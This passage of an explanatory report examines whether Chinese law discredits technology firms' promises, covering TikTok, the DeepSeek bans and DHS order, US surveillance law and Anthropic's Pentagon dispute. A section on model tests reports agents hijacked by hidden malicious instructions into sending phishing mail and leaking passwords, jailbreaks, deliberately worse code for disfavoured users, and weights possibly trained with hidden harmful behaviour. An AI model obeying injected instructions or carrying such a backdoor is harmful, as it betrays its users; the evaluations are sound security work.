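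The remaining risk from the algorithm depends largely on who writes later versions of the code. If the venture's own engineers do, an order from Beijing to ByteDance would have little effect on Americans. A Western buyer of Huawei's 5G technology could similarly have rewritten its software. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, Oracle again has to find anything hidden in them, which American officials in 2022 did not believe it could do. Retraining does not remove this problem, because it changes what the algorithm has learned from users but not necessarily the code around it.

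Data could also leave through the parts of the business that the venture does not run. Nkhwashu (2026) reports in *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban* that TikTok's global business will continue to manage advertising, marketing and online shopping in the United States, and to connect the American app with the worldwide one. Advertisers and shops need some information about what people watch and buy. Any of this information that reaches ByteDance's staff in China is as exposed to Chinese law as it was before the deal.

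The deal also needed Beijing's consent. Trump publicly thanked President Xi Jinping for approving it and said Xi "could have gone the other way". The Chinese government could therefore effectively veto the remedy Congress had designed to end its influence.

The American government now treats the app as much safer. According to Masnick, Bode and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt, government lawyers concluded in July 2026 that a 2022 ban on TikTok on government devices no longer covers the venture's app. The ban applies to any successor app developed or provided by ByteDance or a company it owns. Techdirt has long ridiculed the campaign against TikTok, but it reasonably points out that people are using the same app as before and that ByteDance still owns almost a fifth of the company behind it.

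The joint venture covers only the United States. ByteDance still owns the app that people use in Europe and elsewhere, so a Chinese government order to ByteDance could expose their data in all the ways that worried American officials in 2022.

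## How has the argument been applied to DeepSeek and other Chinese AI developers?

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek's chatbot within days of its success in January 2025. Some cited Chinese security law, while others cited breaches of privacy law. In July 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove all DeepSeek products and other companies' products built on its models. The argument about Chinese law is strong against the chatbot, which sends what users type to China, but much weaker against a copy of a model that an agency runs on its own computers.

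DeepSeek did far less than Huawei or TikTok to reassure foreigners. In early 2025 it stated in its privacy policy that it stored users' data on servers in China and could share data with the authorities to comply with the law. A government that banned the chatbot could therefore rely on the policy itself, with no promise to discount.

### Three ways to use the same model

Most people use DeepSeek through its own app or website. If a civil servant pastes a draft contract into the chatbot, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China. A Chinese security agency could then demand it under Article 35 of the Data Security Law.

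Businesses can also pay to connect their own software to DeepSeek's servers through an application programming interface (API). Data sent this way is just as exposed to Chinese law, but the people it is about may not know that DeepSeek is involved. A travel company's booking assistant, for example, could pass customers' questions to DeepSeek and show the answers under its own name. The company could reduce the risk by removing names and passport numbers before sending the questions.

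The third way is to download the open weights and run the model on the user's own computers, or on machines rented from a company such as Microsoft. The prompts then never reach DeepSeek, so it would have nothing to hand over if the Ministry of State Security asked. The ministry could still order DeepSeek to change how a model behaves, but the order would have to come before the company published the weights, because DeepSeek cannot alter a downloaded copy.

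Microsoft has treated DeepSeek's app differently from its model. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app because of the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would shape the answers. Microsoft was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model to cloud customers, running on Microsoft's own servers.

### The first restrictions

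Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek under privacy law alone, on grounds that would apply equally to an American company. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it kept the data. The two companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority found this answer completely inadequate and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

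South Korea's privacy regulator also found that DeepSeek had committed an ordinary breach of privacy rules by sending what users typed to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 and resumed them in late April, after changing its practices. The South Korean ministries that blocked the chatbot that February were worried about its data collection and possible information leaks, according to The Korea Times.

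Taiwan and Australia restricted government use of DeepSeek on security grounds. On 31 January Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies not to use the chatbot, describing it as a Chinese product that sent data across the border and could leak information. Four days later Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. The department cited the risk of "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", the same test Australia had used to exclude Huawei from 5G networks.

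The Czech government followed in July 2025, after a warning from its cyber agency, NÚKIB. The agency objected to how much data DeepSeek collected, how poorly it protected that data, and the Chinese legal and political environment in which it works. The agency exempted open models that ran locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. NÚKIB had reasoned similarly about Chinese law in its warning against Huawei, so it evidently thought it could distrust a Chinese company and still permit software that the company could no longer reach.

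Berlin's privacy case against DeepSeek depended on Chinese law. In June 2025 Meike Kamp, the city's data protection commissioner, reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. She found that DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was as well protected in China as in the EU, and cited the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to access data that Chinese companies hold. As in the Irish case against TikTok, the regulator did not have to prove that any official had used those rights.

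The reason for a restriction determines what the company can do about it. DeepSeek regained access to South Korean app stores by correcting its conduct. To resolve the Australian objection, it would have to move the data, and probably control over the data, out of the Chinese government's reach.

American government bodies acted against DeepSeek one at a time. NASA and the House of Representatives warned their staff against it early in 2025. *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, compared officials' concerns to those behind the federal procurement rule against Huawei. Texas was the first of at least 17 states to ban government use in some form, according to BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek*.

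BGR also quotes an April 2025 report by the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee found that the app "siphons data back" to China, makes its users less secure, and relies on a model that "covertly censors and manipulates information pursuant to Chinese law". It also accused DeepSeek of building the model with stolen American technology, which would be a reason to distrust the company whatever Chinese law required. The censorship claim concerns the model itself, so it applies to downloaded copies as well as the app.

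### The American order of July 2026

Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 replaced these bans with a single rule for civilian agencies. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the order on 24 July 2026 and that DHS published it on 20 October in docket DHS-2026-0628.

Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of an earlier order against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Under the Act, a council of several agencies investigates a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation, and can appeal against an order to the D.C. Circuit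 within 60 days of being notified of it. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the first order under the Act, in September 2025, was against a Swiss company, so the law is not aimed only at China.

The council's recommendations stay confidential, so outsiders cannot judge all the evidence against DeepSeek. The public order has footnotes to DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of DeepSeek's iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The blog gives a fuller account of the order's stated risks than most news reports:

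- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the legal system "permits extensive authority to government cyber and intelligence functions" to access companies' infrastructure.
- When people create accounts on services that DeepSeek hosts, the company collects personal information and may track them by the characteristics of their devices.
- Prompts from government employees or contractors could send sensitive data to China and give its intelligence services useful information about Americans or government programmes.
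- The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds that DHS warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that several of these concerns about privacy and data collection could apply equally to American AI models. The location of the servers and the Chinese state's powers distinguish DeepSeek from an American developer with a similarly intrusive app.

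DHS described those powers more carefully than the D.C. Circuit had in the TikTok case, because its phrase "extensive authority" does not imply standing access to every company's data. DHS also called DeepSeek "privately-owned", so its argument did not depend on the small stake that a Chinese state fund had reportedly bought the month before.

### Who has to remove what

Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A contractor that sold an agency a document search tool built on R1 would have to withdraw it, even if the tool had never connected to DeepSeek.

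The law firm Wiley explains in The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) that standard contract clauses require contractors to make a reasonable inquiry for such products, including among their subcontractors, and to report any they find within three business days. Contractors also may not use DeepSeek when performing a civilian agency's contract, so the rule covers some computers that the government does not own.

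The scope of the phrase "developed using" is unclear. It plainly covers a product that contains DeepSeek's weights, but it might also cover an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or software whose programmers asked DeepSeek for help with the code. That software would contain no part of DeepSeek's model, though it might contain a flaw from code that DeepSeek suggested.

An agency can request an exception if, for example, removal would interfere with a critical function. It must propose other ways to reduce the risk, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides on the request. Requests were due within 60 days of the order. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), the secretary must review the order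 within a year and annually after that.

The Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders for their own systems. Crowell & Moring found that neither order includes reasons for excluding DeepSeek, and that the civilian order is broader because it also covers products developed using DeepSeek's models. Under these three orders alone, the search tool built on R1 would be barred from a Department of Agriculture computer, but it is unclear whether it would be barred from a more sensitive military one.

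Congress had passed a narrower restriction in December 2025. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, requires the removal of "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. It also requires exceptions for research and national security purposes; analysts studying Chinese AI, for example, need to run Chinese models.

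### Do servers in China justify removing local copies?

If an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on a computer with no outside connection, its prompts stay on that computer, so the location of DeepSeek's servers doesn't matter. DHS evidently knew this, because it limited its remark about account data to "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models, but it still ordered agencies to remove every copy.

The department's warning about malware applies to local copies of the model, but the evidence it gave concerns DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the order, which supports the warning by citing critical flaws in the app. NowSecure had found that the app sent some data without encryption and used outdated encryption for other data. Those flaws do not affect local copies, because an agency can run the weights, which are files of numbers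 that other software reads, without installing the app.

A better reason for a blanket ban is that agencies cannot easily check how a vendor uses a model. A supplier might tell an agency that its tool runs on local weights when, through carelessness or to save money, it sends some requests to DeepSeek's API. A ban spares the agency from having to inspect every product, and the agency loses little when there are many other models to choose from. But because this argument depends on inspection being difficult, an agency that had built its own isolated system would have a good case for an exception.

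Someone could also have trained harmful behaviour into the weights before DeepSeek published them, in a way that ordinary tests would miss. The state's power over DeepSeek would matter in that case, because the state could compel the company to do this before publication. However, the public parts of the order contain no evidence that this has happened, and the danger does not depend on where DeepSeek keeps its servers.

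DHS could have banned DeepSeek's own services and any product that contacts them, and required testing for everything else. The Czech approach was close to this. The weakness of such a policy is that it depends on how much the tests can detect.

### What the tests of the models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them (R1, a later version of R1 named R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The testers downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on their own servers, so the results apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

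One set of tests covered agents, which are models that use software such as email to carry out tasks. The testers hid malicious instructions in the material the agents worked with. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' passwords.

The centre also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the centre's judgement, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did on politically sensitive questions.

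These large differences are good reasons not to give R1-0528 access to an official's inbox. They are weak evidence of state influence, though, because a developer that spends little on safety training would get similar results without any order from the state. In January 2025 researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested several models with 50 harmful prompts. R1 blocked none of them, but Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, also failed to block 96%. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the results to promote American AI, but its measurements don't depend on his conclusions. The centre's results are also dated, because DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, in April 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026).

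In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported on a test in which it asked DeepSeek's R1 to write code and added irrelevant political details to some of the requests. Without those details, about 19% of the code had serious security flaws. The rate rose to about 27% when the request mentioned that the customer ran industrial equipment in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

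CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than sabotage of Beijing's opponents. The experiment cannot distinguish the two, because both would produce worse code for the same customers. British inspectors had a similar problem with the flaws in Huawei's software.

Censorship is the clearest example of Chinese law shaping models that people use abroad. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models to comply. Some of the censorship remains in the weights, though the amount varies by model and language. In a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the NIST centre found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. Users can remove some of it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American search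 company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen killings.

DeepSeek's compliance with a published content rule shows that it follows Chinese regulation even when this makes its product less attractive to foreigners. It does not show whether DeepSeek has received a secret order about data. Such an order would concern what happens on the company's servers, so no test of the model's weights could detect it. The objection to the app would therefore remain even if the model got a perfect score on such a test.

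### American developers make the same argument

In proposals for a national AI plan sent to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei. It warned against building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure because the company "could be compelled by the CCP to manipulate its models to cause harm". Unlike the usual concern about data, this argument would apply to open-weight models if DeepSeek manipulated them before publishing them.

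OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" had little support at the time, when DeepSeek had no outside investors. If OpenAI meant only that the party-state can pressure any Chinese company, the label applies to every developer in China and does not distinguish DeepSeek from the rest.

Anthropic applied the argument to its own customers. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or other countries where it does not sell its products, regardless of where the customer operates. It said that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, which makes pressure hard to resist regardless of what the people who work there would prefer. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group would lose access because its parent could give it orders. Lawyers have applied the same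 reasoning to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries.

OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Chinese developers, whose cheap open models take business from them. OpenAI would gain customers if governments treated DeepSeek as another Huawei, and in the same submission it asked for lighter US regulation so that America could stay ahead of China. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the company's rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That loss makes its stated concern more believable, but the rule also stopped Chinese competitors from using its models to improve their own. Neither company offered new evidence about how the Chinese state treats AI developers, so their statements add little to the case that governments had already made.

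### How DeepSeek and Beijing replied

DeepSeek has said very little publicly about any of this. It did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked about the American order, according to the AP story on the website of KSAT, a Texas television station. In 2025 it claimed that European law did not apply to it, which was a poor defence because Europeans could download its service. It could have argued that its open weights let foreigners use its models without trusting the company, which would have been a better answer than any promise to refuse the state's demands.

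In February 2025, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry responded to the first bans by saying that the government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally, and never would. This assurance does not address the main concern, because a demand for DeepSeek's data under Article 35 would be legal in China.

Beijing's reply to the 2026 order was mostly about trade and diplomacy. The commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). It said the order disregarded understandings between Presidents Xi and Trump, urged the United States to use the two countries' dialogue on AI instead, and threatened "all necessary measures".

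The complaint about discrimination has some merit where DHS cited risks that American chatbots share. But in its published remarks, the ministry does not dispute DHS's account of Chinese law, which is the reason for treating DeepSeek differently. KSAT reports that a week earlier, Beijing had proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. China, too, treats powerful models as a matter of national security, although restricting exports is different from distrusting foreign models.

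### Kimi, Qwen and the other developers

DeepSeek is the only developer named in the DHS order. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have raised similar worries among American officials. The legal argument applies equally to them, since a prompt typed into Kimi's app is subject to the same Chinese laws if Moonshot holds it in China.

DeepSeek probably attracted more bans than other Chinese developers because it became famous first. Poor security does not explain the difference. In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau checked five Chinese AI apps against 15 security indicators. DeepSeek failed eight, the fewest of the five, while Alibaba's Tongyi app, which runs on Qwen, failed 11.

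Several American measures could still reach the others:

- **The supply-chain council.** In June 2025 members of Congress from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would have the council list AI from China and other adversary countries and generally bar federal agencies from using it. Without a new law, the council can still recommend orders against one supplier at a time.
- **The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.** The department added Alibaba and Baidu, another AI developer, on 8 June 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The list restricts Pentagon contracts and depends on alleged links to China's military or its defence industry, not on a general duty to help intelligence agencies.
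- **The Commerce Department's Entity List.** Companies on it generally need a licence to receive American technology. Reuters reported in June 2026 that officials had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the list the year before, but had held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Aaj News' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026).

In September 2026 American security agencies also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other developers of copying American models on a large scale, but Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite that accusation.

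The allegation against Alibaba is more specific than anything in the public case against DeepSeek. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* described a White House memo accusing Alibaba of giving China's government and military access to customers' data, including internet addresses and payment records. Alibaba denied it, and the newspaper could not verify it. If the claim is true, a large Chinese technology company has given the state the kind of help that critics fear. Yet civilian agencies have an order to remove DeepSeek but no equivalent order for Alibaba's Qwen.

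## Is Chinese law different in kind from American law on this point?

American law also lets the government compel technology companies to hand over foreigners' messages in secret. On paper this power is about as broad as China's, and in places more explicit. The main difference is that an American company can fight an order in court, and the public often learns of the dispute, though sometimes only years later. This makes an American company's promise to contest orders more believable, but it adds little credibility to a promise never to hand over foreign users' data.

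### The case for treating both countries alike

One objection is that if a secret legal duty makes Huawei's promise worthless, a similar duty makes an American company's promise worthless too, so foreigners should discount both or neither. At least three US legal powers support this objection.

The broadest is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It lets intelligence agencies target non-Americans they reasonably believe to be abroad, and requires American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). China's Data Security Law caps the fine for a company that refuses a demand at about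 $74,000.

The FBI can use national security letters to demand phone, bank and credit records and the identity of an account's owner without asking a judge. It can't use them to obtain the content of messages. It can also forbid a recipient to reveal a letter. The FBI sent between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to produce data they control even if they store it abroad. It makes explicit that a demand to the parent company can reach a server in another country, whereas lawyers can only infer this about Chinese law. In June 2025 a French senator asked a Microsoft executive testifying under oath to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. This was a much weaker assurance than the one Ren Zhengfei had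 given foreign customers.

American surveillance powers can reach the kind of customer who worries about Huawei. The approved subjects for Section 702 surveillance include "foreign governments and related entities", which could include a European trade negotiator's emails. Those emails are hard to fit under the narrow reading of China's intelligence law. Congress also widened the range of companies that must help in a 2024 law, which Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, testified lets the government compel "a dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

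Foreigners would gain little from the warrant requirement that Congress is debating. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) points out that the requirement would cover only searches for Americans' communications. Similar gaps in foreigners' protection led the EU's highest court to strike down two data-transfer arrangements with the United States.

### Section 702 after its repeal

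Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but the surveillance continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders to companies remain binding until they run out. In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection, which the Brennan Center calculates can continue until 17 March 2027.

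If Congress does nothing by then, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. American law would then be much closer to how its defenders already describe it. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that supporters of the old law hope to revive it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over. The question was still open in mid-November.

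### The two systems compared

| | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may order help | State security, police and military intelligence | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence (Section 702); the FBI (letters); criminal investigators (CLOUD Act) |
| For what purposes | Intelligence work, which the law does not define; national security; criminal cases | Foreign intelligence on approved subjects; terrorism and counter-intelligence cases; criminal cases |
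| Does a judge approve? | The statutes do not require it | Once a year for the whole Section 702 programme; not for letters; case by case for a warrant to read messages |
| Can the company contest the order? | It can complain, and under some laws can sue over a penalty | Yes, in court |
| May the company speak about it? | Not if the order is a state secret | Usually not about a single order, but it may publish totals in broad ranges |
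| What does the state publish? | No known figures or rulings on such orders | Yearly totals and many court opinions, with secret passages removed |

The two systems differ less in the purposes for which they allow intelligence collection than American officials tend to imply. The American rules are more detailed, but they allow collection about "foreign governments", a category that covers much of what any intelligence service wants to know.

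The court's annual approval is a real check, because judges examine the agencies' procedures and past violations and can restrict or end the programme. But no judge decides whether the agencies may read a particular German's email. In 2025 the agencies had individual court orders for an estimated 557 foreign targets, and about 630 times as many targets under Section 702.

### Do American courts and published refusals make the difference?

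Defenders of the American system reply that customers should look at what happens when someone refuses a government request. In January 2025 the surveillance court rejected an FBI request to use a classified technique because the FBI had not shown probable cause, and the government published the opinion that July. No comparable Chinese ruling is known. However, the American ruling does not show what happens when a company refuses, because the refusal came from a judge.

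Tanner noted in 2017 that American corporations and foundations had filed many lawsuits over national security letters and their secrecy clauses, an option that China's intelligence law does not offer. He added that Chinese rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider threats to national security, so a company might struggle to find a lawyer willing to take its case.

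The best-known American cases show that suing often doesn't stop the state:

- Yahoo refused to comply with orders under the forerunner of Section 702. The surveillance court compelled it to obey in 2008, and Yahoo lost on appeal. The appeal ruling appeared in 2009, but Yahoo's name remained secret until 2013.
- Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland and won in an appeals court in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act, which ended the case in the government's favour.
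- Apple publicly refused in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court settled the question.

Microsoft's victory lasted less than two years, and Yahoo never won. Customers benefited mainly by learning what the government had demanded and that each company had resisted, which is evidence that its promise to resist was sincere.

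American companies have also complied in secret. For years, phone companies gave the National Security Agency records of a large share of Americans' calls. The public got proof only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, leaked a court order. That August the surveillance court noted that no company had ever challenged the orders. Two years later an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

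Yahoo is an awkward example for the defenders. Reuters reported in October 2016 that the company had secretly built a program in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email on behalf of American intelligence or law enforcement officials. Yahoo called the article misleading. If the report is right, Yahoo fought one secret order in court but apparently obeyed a much broader one seven years later without challenging it, which its customers could not have predicted from its record.

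The American government also keeps a good deal secret. The court's March 2026 order was still unpublished in early December, although two senior senators had asked in April for its release within 15 days. Grayer's *FISA* (2026) reports that a government oversight board has mentioned, without explaining, a "highly sensitive technique" that the court first authorised in 2022. President Trump dismissed three members of that board in January 2025, leaving it without a quorum. An opinion article, Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026), describes the programme's oversight bodies as "deliberately disabled".

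Even so, the American record is much easier to learn from than the Chinese one. It includes lost cases, a court's criticism of the government and newspaper reports that nobody went to prison for publishing. American company leaders can also criticise the law while subject to it. AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, said in March 2026 that Section 702 "needs to be reformed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Jack Ma fared far worse after publicly criticising Chinese regulators.

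### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

The AI developer Anthropic tested how much an American company can resist the military's demands. The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

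On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also kept contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

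Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The judge found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. She also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

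On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation, two to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the Department of Homeland Security had also used against DeepSeek. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case requires an adversary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Western governments had similarly reasoned that good intentions on Huawei's part would not remove the risk they saw.

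On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The court does not appear to have decided on the request by early December.

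Those who see a deep difference between the two countries can cite Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic published its reasons, sued the military, won in one court and kept operating, and no Chinese technology company is known to have refused its government so openly. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired senior officers and employees of Anthropic's competitors.

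The penalty for refusing supports the opposite view. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked the measures before it, but in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the parallel designation, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude while that case continued. Another American company might reasonably conclude that refusing the state is legal but ruinous. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

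The case is less useful as evidence about secret orders for data. The Pentagon wanted different contract terms, and any government may choose its suppliers, as the California judge accepted. If Anthropic had received a Section 702 order instead, it could not have published its reasons for refusing. Hegseth also never carried out his threat to compel the company, so no court decided whether he could have.

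### Beijing warns about American AI

China's Ministry of State Security issued warnings of its own in June 2026, cautioning developers about "relay services", grey-market platforms that resell access to foreign AI models, as Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. The ministry's concerns were mostly about the resellers. They included weak encryption, retained data and sellers who secretly substitute a different model, according to TechRadar's *The great AI Irony*.

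In July China's industry ministry said its cybersecurity platform had found a "security back-door vulnerability" in certain versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that could send users' data to a remote server without consent. Constantin (2026) reports in *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* that the ministry told users to uninstall or upgrade those versions. By allowing an upgrade, the ministry treated the problem as one Anthropic could fix, whereas the American order against DeepSeek offers the company no such remedy.

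In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not allege that anyone had used them against China, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026).

In the reported parts of these warnings, Chinese officials rely more on technical flaws and dangerous capabilities than on American law. They could also have made the legal argument, because a programmer in Shanghai who sends code to an American AI service is a foreigner abroad and could become a Section 702 target if the law covers that company. American officials raise the same concern about DeepSeek, so they can hardly call it absurd.

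### Which promises does the difference affect?

Chinese and American law differ only in degree in what the state may demand from a company. But the difference in what a company can do about a demand is large enough to call a difference in kind, because American judges can rule against the security agencies and Chinese judges are not known to do so. This second difference depends on independent courts, a free press and working oversight, so it could shrink even if no statute changed.

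If a company can read its foreign users' data, its promise never to give that data to its home government deserves little weight, whether the company is Chinese or American. A promise to fight improper orders deserves more weight when it comes from Apple or Microsoft, which have public records of doing so. Statements about past orders are also more informative in the United States, where companies can publish approximate totals and the government publishes its own totals.

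The Anthropic case adds evidence about whether a company will keep its promises to limit what a government may do with its product. Anthropic kept two restrictions after the state threatened it and continued to defend them after the penalty. Ren's vow to close Huawei has never been tested in this way.

Washington doesn't have to treat both countries' companies alike. An American agency that wants to keep its files from Beijing would have reason to prefer an American supplier even if the two legal systems were identical, because it is worried about spying by China, not by its own government. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya may want to keep its files from both governments. It would then have good reason to discount both countries' companies' promises about data, though it is somewhat more likely to learn afterwards that a company broke its promise if the company is American.

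## Does the argument rule out credible pledges on AI safety?

The argument about Chinese law gives foreigners a strong reason to discount an AI developer's promise to protect their data, but only a weak reason to discount its promise to test models before release. China's intelligence services would gain from reading the data, but no one in the Chinese government would obviously gain from untested models. Chinese developers have made several pledges about testing and risk since 2024. They have published little evidence that they keep these pledges, though no public evidence links this lack of disclosure to state orders.

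### What Chinese developers have pledged

In May 2024 Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the first companies to sign the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to set limits on the risks their models could pose, to plan what they would do if a model exceeded one, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined that month, according to MLex (2025).

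Far more Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The first 17 signatories, in December 2024, included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, as well as the state-owned China Mobile. Moonshot was not among them. The text has six commitments:

1. Appoint someone responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team and define "realistic" risk baselines.
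2. Test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.
3. Encrypt operational data and restrict access to "authorized use only".
4. Look for security flaws in the hardware and software that run the models, report them, and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and tell the public about each model's limits and risks.
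6. Research new dangers, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents, and share the findings.

The commitments are loosely worded in places that matter to foreigners. The third doesn't specify who may authorise access, so a developer that gave a customer's file to an officer who lawfully demanded it could claim to have kept the commitment. The second lists industry, education, healthcare, finance and law as critical areas for testing, but not hacking or biological weapons.

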